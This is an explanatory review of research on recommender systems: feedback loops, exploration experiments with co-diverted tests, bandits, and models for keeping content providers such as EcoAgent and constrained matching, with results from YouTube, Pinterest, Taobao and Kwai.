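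*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose tastes change. Its main simulation has one user and 100 items, and the recommender shows her five items at each of 5,000 steps. Her interest in each item is a number. She clicks half the time when it is 0 and 73% of the time when it is 1. A click changes her interest by a small fixed amount that depends on the item, and a showing without a click changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. If a click on an item adds 0.01 and her interest is 1, it rises by 0.01 in 73% of showings and falls by 0.01 in the other 27%, an average gain of about 0.005 per showing. Her interest therefore tends to climb, which makes further clicks more likely. If it starts below 0, it tends to fall.

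Jiang and colleagues tried five recommenders, and all except the random one soon narrowed to showing five items. The user's interests moved fastest under a recommender that picked the items whose clicks had the largest effect on her, which Jiang and colleagues describe as maximising her long-run engagement. Her interests moved next fastest under a recommender that always knew her current interests, followed by two bandits. Random recommendations also moved her interests, but much more slowly.

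In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, perfect knowledge of users' interests is the benchmark for a healthy system, because the problems there come from bad data, but in Jiang and colleagues' it speeds up the narrowing, because exposure changes those interests. Exploration helps less in that case. A little random noise even accelerated the drift in interests by uncovering items with stronger effects, though more noise slowed it. The best remedy was to combine exploration with a steady supply of new items, which kept any single item from being shown too often. The drift is a consequence of the model's design, since Jiang and colleagues prove that, under the rule they simulate, interest in any item the platform keeps showing will eventually grow or fall without limit. The simulation can therefore show which recommenders produce the drift fastest, but not whether real interests behave this way.

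### A test that divides the catalogue

An ordinary A/B test can hide the benefit of exploration because it splits the users, but both groups draw on the same catalogue. Suppose the treated group gets a recommender that explores, and that recommender shows a good new video to its first hundred viewers. The platform now has evidence that people like the video, so the control group's recommender starts to show it too. Exploration has worked, but the test shows no difference because the same videos now succeed in both groups. The treated users have also sat through some dull videos that the control group didn't see, so exploration can look purely harmful.

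Su and colleagues solved this problem on their short-video platform with a *co-diverted test*, which divides the items as well as the users. They assigned random shares of the catalogue to a treated group and a control group, and users in each group could see only their own group's items. They kept each provider's videos in the same group so that one video's success couldn't help the provider's other videos in the other group.

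A test of exploration has to include the same share of items as of users, for example 5% of each. Suppose a full launch would give 100,000 new videos a total of 10 million exploratory showings a day, or 100 each. A test on 5% of users has only 500,000 showings, which is five per video if all 100,000 are included, too few to establish anything. Limiting the test to 5% of the videos brings the number back to 100 each, as in a full launch.

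In the main experiment, the treated group's recommender reserved some places in the feed for videos that were new or had few positive interactions. It chose these videos by their similarity to what the user had watched, and the usual ranking model ordered them. The normal system filled the other places, and all the places in the control group's feed. A video stopped being eligible for the reserved places once it had collected a set number of positive interactions, and Su and colleagues counted only the interactions after that point.

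| Positive interactions after exploration | Time allowed | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The gain from exploration fell by half between the thresholds of 100 and 1,000 interactions, so many of the extra videos stalled early, but it held at about 50% from 10,000 upwards. If exploration had only helped weak videos, the gain should have faded at these higher thresholds. Among videos past 10,000, the distribution of success had much the same shape in both groups, which suggests that the control group's recommender missed future hits about as often as it missed modest successes. Su and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and the figure for 10 million interactions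 probably rests on the fewest videos.

The treated users had only so much time, so the additional hits must have drawn much of their audience from other videos. A larger discoverable catalogue therefore doesn't mean that total viewing grew by half. Su and colleagues don't report which videos lost viewers.

The gap between the groups widened over time because providers in the treated group made more videos that found an audience. Su and colleagues leave the reason for this to future research. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, which is that a guaranteed testing period gives new creators a higher return on their effort. Some of the measured growth may therefore come from how providers responded, rather than from the recommender's better knowledge of existing videos.

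### Do users benefit?

The co-diverted test measured the catalogue. Su and colleagues ran a separate test to find out whether the catalogue's size matters to users. For four weeks, they hid a random share of all videos from each user in a treated group. Different users lost different videos, so no video disappeared from the platform. The retrieval systems proposed extra candidates to make up for the hidden ones. If the test hid 20% of the catalogue, a system that normally proposed 400 videos would propose 500 and lose about 100 of them. The ranking model therefore had as many candidates as before, drawn from a smaller catalogue.

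The outcome was the number of *satisfied daily active users*, meaning people for whom a model trained on satisfaction surveys classified at least some of that day's interactions as satisfying. This number fell when the catalogue shrank, and it fell further with larger cuts and as the weeks went by. Over the range tested, the number of satisfied users rose roughly linearly with the size of the discoverable catalogue. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration benefits users in the long run by enlarging the catalogue.

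This argument is weakest where it infers the effect of adding videos from the effect of removing them. A random cut removes some of a user's favourites, while exploration adds videos that the old system worked without, so losing a tenth of the catalogue could easily hurt more than gaining a tenth would help. The similar spread of success in the two groups of the main experiment is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the added videos were as good as the others. But Su and colleagues caution that the linear relation might hold only within a certain range, and that the benefit could level off once the catalogue is large enough.

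They also tested the data loop directly, which neither of these experiments does. They kept separate logs for two groups of users, one with an exploring recommender and one without, and trained a ranking model on each log. Both models then served recommendations through the same system, without exploration, so they differed only in their training data. The model trained on the exploratory log was less uncertain in its predictions and produced higher user satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Exploration thus improved later recommendations even for users whose own recommendations included no exploration.

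### Exploring where the model is unsure

Reserved slots treat every new video as equally worth testing. Su and colleagues also tried the *neural linear bandit*, which explores more where the ranking model knows less. The ranking model is a neural network that predicts whether a user will watch a video to the end. For each pair of user and video, its last layer produces a list of 128 numbers, φ, and the final score is a weighted sum of them. The bandit keeps this score and calculates how uncertain it is:

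$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \phi, \qquad \Sigma = \varepsilon I + \sum_{t} \phi_t \phi_t^{\top}$$

The matrix Σ accumulates the φ of every logged showing, σ² sets the overall strength of exploration, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The fewer showings with a similar φ the log contains, the larger the variance.

The bandit then draws a random score for each video from a bell curve centred on the model's prediction, with this variance, and ranks the videos by these scores. This is called *posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling. The "posterior" is the bell curve, which describes which values are plausible given the data so far. Suppose an established video has a predicted score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new one has 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The new video ranks higher in about 31% of draws. If its standard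 deviation were also 0.1, it would rank higher in only about one in 400. Posterior sampling therefore gives regular chances to videos whose scores are uncertain, and very few to those whose scores are lower with little uncertainty.

Inverting Σ after every showing would be too slow at this scale, so the platform adds to the matrix continuously and inverts it once per training run. Su and colleagues checked the uncertainty estimates against the disagreement among five separately trained versions of the model. Both measures were higher for newer and less popular videos and were almost unrelated to how active the user was.

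In a co-diverted test with 5% of users and items, the bandit increased the number of videos passing 100 positive interactions in a week by 5.33%, and the number passing 1,000 by 5.66%. These gains are far smaller than those from the reserved slots. One likely reason is that the bandit works in the ranking stage, so it can promote only videos the retrieval systems have already proposed.

A user-split test ran for six weeks with 0.3% of traffic in each group. Positive interactions with fresh videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on how recent the videos were. Users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. Growth in the catalogue is unlikely to explain this, because both groups shared one catalogue and 0.3% of users are too few to change it much. Su and colleagues suggest that the bandit helped people discover new interests, and that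 users of short videos like fresh material. Exploration may therefore benefit users before the catalogue grows, which is sooner than the catalogue argument implies.

### The cost of exploring, and who should see a new item first

*Online Matching* describes how YouTube made exploration less wasteful by learning quickly from users' reactions. The system groups users into thousands of clusters with similar tastes and gives each cluster a shortlist of new videos. One user's reaction then informs what others in the cluster see, typically within 45 minutes. A slower system keeps showing poor videos after users have rejected them. When the engineers added 20 minutes of delay, the total reward from explored videos fell by 11.8%, and with 40 minutes it fell by 22.8%.

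In one arrangement, the system explored on 2% of traffic and used what it learned to recommend fresh videos on the other 98%. Satisfied engagement fell by 0.19% in the 2% and rose by 0.15% in the 98%. Spread over all traffic, the loss from exploration was about 0.004%, so a small group of users can test videos for everyone with very little loss of engagement.

YouTube also ran a co-diverted test, giving each group a tenth of the fresh videos and 6% of users. More videos exceeded various levels of daily exposure, while engagement fell by 0.05%. Exposure counts how often a video is shown, so it is a weaker measure of the discoverable catalogue than Su and colleagues' count of positive interactions after exploration.

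The two-video example involved only chance, but a video can also fail because the platform showed it to the wrong people. An excellent chess video will look mediocre if its first viewers don't care for chess. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to reduce such mismatches in a large short-video system at Google. It withholds a new video from a user whose predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the video's average so far. Suppose a video has satisfied 60 of its first 200 viewers. Its average is 30%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the system won't show it to someone with a predicted chance of 20%. In a live test that divided both users and items, the filter cut exploratory showings by 20%, and the number of items available to the main recommender still rose by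 10%.

*Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), by the same Google team, explains the problem with giving every new item the same number of showings. Some showings are wasted on items that would succeed without help or fail with any amount, while some promising items stop just short of success. The team's system predicts each item's chance of becoming discoverable at different levels of exposure. Items that are likely to succeed get only the showings they need, and borderline items get the maximum. Unlikely items get showings in proportion to how well users respond, in case the prediction is wrong. After Google deployed the system, exposure shifted towards less popular items, but the paper doesn't report how much the catalogue grew.

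### Evidence from Pinterest and Taobao

Pinterest comes closest to repeating Su and colleagues' work on another company's platform. Its engineers, Gudmundsson and colleagues, found that much of the disadvantage of new items came from prediction errors that exploration alone wouldn't fix. Past engagement strongly predicts future engagement, so ranking models come to depend on it and underrate items without any. The engineers therefore hid random parts of the engagement history during training, which forced the model to rely more on content. They combined this with separate searches for new items and with exploration bonuses, including a version of the neural linear bandit that adds the uncertainty to the score instead of drawing at random.

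They considered a co-diverted test, in which each group of users sees only a small part of the catalogue, but rejected it. Dividing the catalogue consistently across search, the home feed and related items would have taken too many resources. Users also don't behave as they would on the full platform, so the test can't measure effects on them accurately. The restriction also makes the product worse for them, which limits how many such tests can run at once.

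Pinterest instead kept a group of users who saw only items created before the experiment began. The comparison group got new items too, but Pinterest removed an equal number of items at random from that group's catalogue, so that the experiment measured the value of fresh items and not of a larger catalogue. The gain in successful sessions from fresh items was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America and 49% larger elsewhere. In 2025, fresh items increased shopping sessions by 18.5%. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that this was 5.3 times the gain in other sessions in North America and 8.3 times the gain elsewhere, which implies that those gains were roughly 3.5% and 2%.

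Over the same year, the number of new items reaching Pinterest's engagement threshold within 28 days rose by 41%, and the number of providers with more than a set share of engagement rose by 99%. Both figures compare one year with the next, so other changes at Pinterest may have contributed. The threshold also counts engagement that an item received while exploration was still helping it, so the 41% isn't comparable with Su and colleagues' 50%. Long-running comparisons with users who didn't get the new system provide better evidence. Users who got it engaged with little-tested items 37% more on the home feed, 27% more on related items and 13% more in search. These results support the claim that a platform can get more new items seen without driving users away, but they don't test whether a larger discoverable catalogue makes users more satisfied.

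An experiment at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao shows exploration failing. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, inserted random items from categories that a user hadn't seen in the past 15 days into the video feed. The number of newly encountered categories rose by only 0.12% and video views fell by 0.17%, neither of them statistically significant. The ranking model had overestimated how much people would like unfamiliar categories. (Pinterest's models erred in the opposite direction, but for items that were new to the platform, whereas Taobao's categories were new only to the user.)

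Taobao did better by saving items that the ranker had scored highly over the past 30 days but that hadn't made it into the feed. Offering these again raised the number of newly encountered categories by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%. This is an easy way to broaden what one user sees, but it depends on the ranker's existing scores, so it would never offer video B, which scored too low to be saved. Because Fan and colleagues used a user-split test, their results can't show whether either method enlarged the catalogue.

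### Would a long-horizon recommender explore by itself?

Su and colleagues' experiments are the only ones here that track whether items surfaced by exploration go on to hold an audience on their own for months. They come from a single platform, which hasn't disclosed the absolute size of its discoverable catalogue. There is therefore no way to tell whether a 50% increase started from a baseline closer to one video in ten finding an audience or one in ten thousand.

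The exploration in these experiments came from reserved slots, bandits and similar additions, none of which involves planning for one user's long-run engagement. A long-horizon recommender has some reason to show a user new things, since it may discover an interest that brings her back, but it has much less reason to test a new video for the benefit of other users. In the two-video example, the fifth person to see B risks wasting a few minutes, and if B turns out to be good, most of the benefit goes to thousands of later viewers. Lengthening the horizon doesn't bring that benefit into the objective, which still adds up only one user's rewards.

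The closest evidence about reinforcement learning from a live system is the YouTube test in which off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most-proposed videos. But both groups in that test had the same time horizon, and YouTube measured what the retrieval system proposed, not how many of those videos later gained a lasting audience.

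## What happens when providers leave, and can a recommender be trained to keep them?

A recommender can find good new items through exploration only if providers keep making them. Most providers need an audience to continue, whether for the money or the encouragement, and the recommender largely determines which of them get one.

Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, proposed a model of provider exit that later work builds on. A provider leaves for good if its audience falls below its viability threshold in any period. The platform knows every user's tastes and every provider's threshold, so any harm comes from how it divides users' attention among providers, not from the data loop.

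### Six users and three providers

Their smallest example places users and providers along a line, where distance stands for mismatch. A user's reward is 2 minus her distance from the provider she sees. Providers A, B and C stand two units apart, and each needs two viewers per period. Users 1 and 2 are at A, user 4 is at B and user 6 is at C. User 3 is between A and B, slightly closer to A, and user 5 is between B and C, slightly closer to B. If users 3 and 5 are each 0.1 from the midpoint, the rewards are as follows.

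| User | Best match, first period | Best match, after C leaves | Users 3 and 5 diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 2 | A: 2 | A: 2 |
| 2 | A: 2 | A: 2 | A: 2 |
| 3 | A: 1.1 | A: 1.1 | B: 0.9 |
| 4 | B: 2 | B: 2 | B: 2 |
| 5 | B: 1.1 | B: 1.1 | C: 0.9 |
| 6 | C: 2 | B: 0 | C: 2 |
| Total | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

A myopic recommender gives everyone their best match and earns 10.2 in the first period. But C leaves because it has only one viewer. User 6 then gets B, which is worth nothing to her, and the total is only 8.2 in every later period. The alternative policy sends user 5 to C and user 3 to B in user 5's place. Each loses 0.2 per period, but all three providers stay and the total is 9.8 every period. After two periods this policy has earned 19.6, compared with 18.4 for the myopic one.

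The two diversions work only together. If the platform moved only user 5, B would have a single viewer and leave instead of C. User 4 would then get nothing, and the total would settle at 8.0, which is worse than not intervening. The platform could also keep all three providers by sending user 3 all the way to C, but user 3 would then get nothing and the total would be 9.1. The platform therefore has to plan the moves jointly, looking for users who lose little by being moved.

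### Choosing whom to keep

Mladenov and colleagues turn this into a constrained matching problem. If each user makes one request per period, it can be written as

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ \sum_{u}\sum_{c} \pi_{u,c}\; r(u,c)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{c}\pi_{u,c}=1,\qquad \pi_{u,c}\le y_c,\qquad \sum_{u}\pi_{u,c}\ \ge\ \nu_c\, y_c,\qquad y_c\in\{0,1\}$$

Here π is the probability that the platform shows provider c to user u, r is the user's reward, and ν is the provider's viability threshold. The variable y is 1 if the platform keeps the provider and 0 if not. The constraints require that every user is shown a provider, that no user is shown a provider the platform has given up, and that every provider it keeps reaches the threshold. The same matching then works in every later period, because no other providers leave.

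The objective contains only the users' rewards, and providers appear only in the constraints. The platform therefore supports a struggling provider when doing so benefits users as a whole, and otherwise lets the provider leave.

Finding the best set of providers is hard, since 50 providers form about 10^15 possible sets. A new provider adds less to users' total reward when there are already many others to choose from, so adding providers one at a time, always taking the one that helps most, is guaranteed to reach at least about 37% of the best possible total. In practice, Mladenov and colleagues used a faster method. They let y take values between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear program, and then rounded the answer.

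They compared this method with a myopic recommender in simulations with 50 providers and about 4,500 users. All topics were about equally popular in the "uniform" version, while in the "skewed" version some had large audiences and others had small, loyal ones. The table gives averages over five runs. The best possible welfare score is 0.

| Topics | Policy | Providers remaining | Average user welfare |
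|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Myopic | 43.8 | −2.41 |
| Uniform | Matching | 48.0 | −1.23 |
| Skewed | Myopic | 34.4 | −5.68 |
| Skewed | Matching | 42.0 | −3.40 |

Matching helped in both versions, and it saved more providers in the skewed one, where the myopic recommender lost nearly a third of them. How well this result applies to a real platform depends on how scarce attention is there. Each simulated provider needed 80 viewers, so keeping all 50 would have taken 4,000 of the roughly 4,500 recommendations available per period. If each provider needed only 10 viewers, far fewer would be at risk, so matching would help less.

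Two more simulations used real data to represent tastes. One treated 250 films from the MovieLens ratings dataset as providers, and the other used 300 popular Twitter accounts. Matching again kept more providers and left users better off on average. However, the exits were simulated, and some were unavoidable. With 1,000 users, one recommendation each and a threshold of 10, at most 100 of the 250 films could survive under any policy.

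### Who pays for it

Some users do worse under the matching policy. In the simulations, these were mostly people whom the myopic recommender had served very well and whose favourite providers were popular enough to survive without help.

Another small example from the same paper shows that the burden can fall almost entirely on one user. Nine users each get a reward of 0.1 from a provider who needs ten viewers. The platform can save that provider by diverting one more user, who loses 0.8 per period. The nine together gain 0.9, so total welfare rises by 0.1. Mladenov and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the largest individual loss from the objective, which lets the platform choose how much total welfare to give up to protect individuals.

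Supporting smaller providers is less of a burden when users see several items and care most about the first. In a version with four recommendations per period, the platform could put a user's favourite first and use the other three places to support smaller providers. Of the 50 providers, 47.2 survived when each recommendation counted a tenth as much as the one before, compared with 34.2 when all four counted equally. The myopic recommender kept 11.8 in both cases.

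Showing less popular providers at random isn't enough to keep them. Mladenov and colleagues tested a policy that picked providers at random, favouring those closer to the user's tastes, and it did worse than the myopic recommender. A provider who needs 80 viewers to stay isn't helped by going from 40 to 60, and the 20 extra viewers come from other providers. Exploration is different because even a few showings can reveal that an item is good.

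### Why a longer horizon doesn't solve the problem

A long-horizon recommender will not necessarily find the better policy, even though that policy is ahead after only two periods. The recommenders described so far add up one user's future rewards, and no single user in the example has a reason to accept the diversion.

User 5 gets 1.1 per period from B and 0.9 from C. She prefers B, so it makes no difference to her if C leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, sending her to C permanently reduces her discounted reward by 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 units. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is 20. A longer horizon increases the loss counted in user 5's sum, but the benefit of keeping C still doesn't appear there, because it goes to user 6. User 6's own sum does fall when C leaves, but the platform can't prevent that by changing what it shows her, because it was already showing her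 C.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call tracing a reward back to the action that caused it *credit assignment*. This is usually hard because the reward is delayed, and a longer horizon can help with that. Here the reward appears in another person's history, so a sum over user 5's history will miss it however long the horizon is. Boutilier and colleagues say that few if any large platforms optimise across all their users and providers together.

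A user can lose a provider she loves, and that loss would lower her own rewards. But if the provider needs 1,000 viewers to stay, her view makes the difference only when exactly 999 others are watching. An effect this small would be practically impossible to learn from one user's log.

The obvious remedy is to maximise everybody's rewards together. The recommender's state would then have to include how close each provider is to leaving. With 50 providers and only ten audience levels for each, that makes 10^50 combinations. Mladenov and colleagues cite this as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would have an advantage over their fixed matching, though, because a recommender that tracked each provider's traffic could intervene when an important provider's traffic was unexpectedly low one week.

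### EcoAgent

Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021) made the problem manageable in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*. Their recommender, EcoAgent, uses the same REINFORCE algorithm as YouTube's system, but its reward also includes the provider's future utility.

EcoAgent keeps a state for each provider as well as for each user. A neural network takes the provider's history as input, including how often the platform recommended the provider's items, how users reacted and which topics they liked. It condenses this history into a list of numbers and is trained so that they predict the provider's future satisfaction with the platform. The recommender receives this list with each candidate item, so it can treat two similar videos differently if one comes from a provider who is about to quit.

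The full objective is a weighted sum,

$$(1-\lambda)\,Q^{u} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{c} Q^{c}$$

where Q^u is the user's discounted future reward, Q^c is the discounted future reward of provider c, and λ (lambda) is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, EcoAgent is an ordinary long-horizon recommender. At λ = 1, it works only for providers.

The sum over providers is hard to compute because each recommendation affects all of them. One gets a viewer and the rest don't, and a platform can't recalculate the futures of millions of providers for every request. Zhan and colleagues therefore assume that a provider who isn't recommended reacts the same way no matter who was recommended instead, so the recommender only has to calculate the effect on the provider it shows.

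A made-up case with three channels shows why.

| Channel | Its future reward if shown | If not shown | Uplift | Total for all three if the platform shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 12 | 10 | 2 | 12 + 4 + 4 = 20 |
| Chess | 7 | 4 | 3 | 10 + 7 + 4 = 21 |
| Cooking | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 + 4 + 5 = 19 |

If the platform showed none of them, the total would be 10 + 4 + 4 = 18. Each entry in the last column is 18 plus that channel's *uplift*, the difference between its future when shown and when not shown. The 18 is the same whatever the platform chooses, so it can be dropped, and the reward for a recommendation becomes

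$$R = (1-\lambda)\,Q^{u} + \lambda\left(Q^{c}_{\text{shown}} - Q^{c}_{\text{not shown}}\right)$$

Suppose the user's own future reward is 6 if she sees the football channel and 5.5 if she sees the chess channel. At λ = 0, the recommender shows her football. At λ = 0.5, football scores 3 + 1 = 4 and chess scores 2.75 + 1.5 = 4.25, so it shows her chess. The choice switches at λ = 1/3.

EcoAgent estimates how a recommendation affected a provider by comparing two predictions from the same network, one based on the provider's actual history and one based on that history with the recommendation deleted. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the recommendation, so that outcome has to be predicted. EcoAgent also predicts the outcome with the recommendation, even though the real one is available, so that any consistent error in the network largely cancels out.

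The method depends on the assumption that recommending one provider doesn't affect another, which is doubtful for close rivals. A chess channel may well care if the platform keeps recommending another chess channel in its place. Zhan and colleagues leave such interference between providers to future work.

EcoAgent also solves the credit-assignment problem only indirectly. It rewards the recommender for a provider's satisfaction, as a proxy for what other users would lose if that provider left. Someone has to choose λ, whereas in the matching problem the value of keeping C comes from user 6's reward. The same λ applies whether the provider is irreplaceable or one of fifty making the same thing.

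### How the simulated providers behave

Zhan and colleagues tested EcoAgent in a simulator because public datasets record what users do but not how providers respond. They built it on RecSim, a Google toolkit for simulating users who change as they interact with a recommender. Mladenov and colleagues also used RecSim, but their providers could only stay or leave. (Google followed RecSim with RecSim NG, which is designed for simulating several kinds of interacting agents.)

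In Zhan and colleagues' simulator, each item has one of ten topics and a quality score that the recommender can't see. A user's reward is a weighted average of the item's quality and how well its topic matches her tastes, and her tastes then move towards the topics she enjoyed. On the provider's side, each step produces an amount of raw feedback,

$$p_t = \mu + \eta_1 m_t + \eta_2 \sum_{i=1}^{m_t} r_i$$

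where m_t is the number of recommendations the provider received and the r_i are the rewards of the users who saw them. The coefficients η₁ and η₂ set how much the provider cares about exposure and about users' reactions. The constant μ is negative, so a provider whom the platform ignores gradually becomes unhappy. Satisfaction depends on all the feedback so far:

$$S_t = f\left(p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_t\right)$$

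The provider's reward at each step is the change in satisfaction. If the reward is positive, the provider makes proportionally more items. Providers also drift towards topics that users liked, and they leave if satisfaction falls below their viability threshold.

The uplift depends heavily on the shape of f. In the main experiments f is logarithmic, so the same feedback raises satisfaction more for a provider who has had little. If f is the natural logarithm, going from 2 units of accumulated feedback to 3 raises satisfaction by 0.41, while going from 20 to 21 raises it by 0.05. EcoAgent's largest uplift therefore comes from struggling providers.

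Each simulated platform ran for 20 steps, with 50 users and 10 providers who each started with 20 items. Zhan and colleagues trained EcoAgent with different values of λ and tested each version on 50 new platforms. As λ rose, providers' total reward increased and more of them survived. Up to a λ of about 0.6, users lost little, and at some settings they did better than with the version trained only for users. At λ = 1, users did noticeably worse, though still better than with random recommendations.

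The gain for users fits the credit-assignment argument. The user-only version maximises each user's future separately, so a version that also optimises for providers can score higher even on the user measure. But Zhan and colleagues don't show that retained providers caused the gain, and with only ten providers and 20 steps, some of it may be due to chance differences in how well each version trained. EcoAgent also learned by testing policies on fresh simulated platforms, while a real company has one platform and would have to learn mostly from old logs.

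### More provider reward, fewer providers

EcoAgent failed when Zhan and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a straight line, so that a recommendation added as much to a popular provider's satisfaction as to that of one about to quit. Uplift then no longer showed which providers needed help, and changing λ made almost no difference to providers' total reward.

They then divided the providers into two groups that differed only in how quickly their satisfaction rose with feedback. For example, a recommendation might add 1 unit of satisfaction for a provider in group A and 2 for one in group B. The recommender can collect the most provider reward by favouring group B, and EcoAgent did so. Total provider reward rose as λ increased. More of group B survived, but group A lost so many members that fewer providers survived overall than under the user-only version.

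EcoAgent maximised its objective, but that objective has no term for provider survival. One provider's rise from 50 to 52 scores higher than another's rise from just below the threshold to just above it. Zhan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using the uplift in each provider's probability of staying instead. That would address this failure, but the platform would have to know how the probability depends on audience.

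### When users leave too

Mladenov and colleagues assume that users stay however bad their recommendations get. Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, let both users and creators leave, so one departure can set off others.

In the paper's introductory example, two creators each need three viewers to stay. Two users like only the first creator, three like only the second, and the sixth likes both but prefers the second. A myopic recommender sends the sixth user to the second creator, which produces 5.87 units of engagement. The first creator then has only two viewers and leaves. The recommender has nothing else those two viewers want, so engagement drops to 3.87 and they leave too. Sending the sixth user to the first creator would have produced 5.5 units in every period and kept both creators and all six users.

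Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that there are platforms of any size on which a myopic recommender ends up with no users and no creators, even though a better policy would have kept them all. The proof assumes that each user needs a fixed number of recommended creators and leaves if even one is missing or not good enough. In the worst case, two creators quit, nobody can get a full list any more, and every user leaves at once. Real users would presumably put up with a shorter list or a dull video, so the theorem shows that a collapse is possible in principle but is little guide to how likely one is.

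There is some evidence of milder cascades on a real platform. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite Qian and Xie (2022), who found that when a star left the streaming site Twitch, people made and watched less in the star's categories, and smaller creators of similar material put in less effort.

Good policies are also much harder to compute when both users and creators can leave. If only creators can leave, the one-at-a-time method is still guaranteed to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best result. Once users can leave too, guaranteeing any fixed fraction is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The proof translates a known hard problem about networks into a platform with users and creators.

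Platforms can still use rules of thumb. One that did well in Huttenlocher and colleagues' simulations starts with the creator who has the fewest potential viewers, assigns that creator as many of them as possible, and then moves on to the next. Creators with broad appeal come later because they can usually find enough viewers among those who remain. The improved version can also take viewers back from an earlier creator, as long as that creator stays above the threshold.

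### Learning which providers are worth keeping

All these models except EcoAgent assume that the platform already knows how much each user likes each provider. *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) studies a platform that has to learn this while providers are deciding whether to stay. It uses a bandit model in which each provider needs a minimum number of showings per period, say a month.

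Even without this uncertainty, chance can drive out a provider who is popular enough on average. Suppose 100 users arrive each month. On average, half like only provider 1 and half like only provider 2, and each provider needs 40 showings a month to stay. A myopic recommender gives each provider about 50. But in about 3.5% of months, fewer than 40 of one kind of user arrive, and the provider they like leaves for good. Over 200 months, this is almost certain to happen at least once, and from then on about half of all users get nothing. The platform can prevent this by occasionally showing a provider to users who like only the other one.

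Whether such a subsidy is worthwhile depends on how many showings the provider needs and how many users like it. If provider 2 needs 60 showings a month and 50 of the 100 users like it, the platform has to show it to 10 people who don't. On average, 90 users are then satisfied each month, compared with about 50 if provider 2 leaves. But if only 10 users like provider 2, keeping it takes 50 showings to users who don't, and only about 50 users are satisfied, compared with 90 if it leaves. Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that neither keeping every provider nor refusing to subsidise any works in general. For each rule, there are cases where it falls short of the best policy by a constant amount per recommendation, however long it runs.

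The proposed algorithms support all the providers while learning which ones matter, then keep only those worth supporting. Under suitable conditions, the total shortfall after T recommendations grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per recommendation is about ten times smaller after a million recommendations than after a thousand.

### What live systems have tried

The best evidence from a live platform comes from Kwai, which has over 10 million creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DualRec, which reverses the usual search by starting with each new video and looking for 200 users whose reactions would encourage its creator. It gives more weight to likes and comments than an ordinary recommender does, and less to watch time, because creators can't see how long somebody watched.

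The reversal creates a problem that ordinary recommenders don't have, because users aren't always available the way videos are. Only about 30% of Kwai's users open the app on a given day, and without a limit on matches per user, the system assigns more than 10,000 videos to some users. DualRec therefore predicts who will visit the next day and stops matching a user once she has ten videos waiting. This prediction raised the share of matched users who visited the next day from 49% to 82%. Matched videos then get a bonus in the normal ranking and receive 2% of all exposures.

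Kwai evaluated DualRec with a co-diverted test, the design that Su and colleagues used for exploration. The number of creators uploading each day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher after 21 days. Measures of user satisfaction didn't fall. The comparison system already gave new videos extra exposure, so the gain was in addition to any effect of that exposure.

This is good evidence that the way a platform distributes attention affects how many providers are active, but it doesn't yet show an effect on how many leave. The daily count can rise because the same people upload more often, even if no one has been persuaded to stay. Three weeks is also short for a decision that may take months. DualRec isn't trained by reinforcement learning and doesn't use thresholds, so it tests the general idea behind EcoAgent but not its method.

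Kuaishou, which runs Kwai, has also applied reinforcement learning to the relationship between a user and a provider. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a 2024 test on Kwai's live streams in which 20% of users got the new system and revenue rose by 38.64%. A later test on Kuaishou's short-video feed raised weekly user retention by 0.021%. Both tests split users into groups that shared one catalogue, so they can't show whether more providers stayed.

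Platforms can measure exit directly. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week test in November and December 2025 on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform. The test compared a recommender built to retain users with one built to maximise matches. Users active in the four weeks before the test counted as lost if they didn't return during it. The engineers also tracked how many companies left, in case the platform was keeping job seekers at the companies' expense. A video platform could count departing creators in much the same way, but it would need a longer test and a co-diverted design.

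### Unknown thresholds and missing newcomers

Real providers don't publish their viability thresholds and may not know them. A hobbyist might carry on for years with 50 viewers, while a studio with salaries to pay might stop at 50,000. The threshold also depends on what rival platforms offer, one of the factors Boutilier and colleagues say their simple example leaves out.

Unknown thresholds are a serious problem for the theory. Ben-Porat and Torkan use algorithms that require the thresholds as input, and they report that a constant loss per recommendation is unavoidable if providers keep their thresholds private. This is because, in the model, the platform can find out how little a provider will accept only by offering less, and by then the provider has left. Mladenov and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin to each threshold to guard against unpredictable traffic, which would also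 help when thresholds are uncertain. But in their simulation, a margin of a quarter would raise each provider's requirement from 80 viewers to 100, so supporting all 50 providers would take 5,000 recommendations when only about 4,500 were available.

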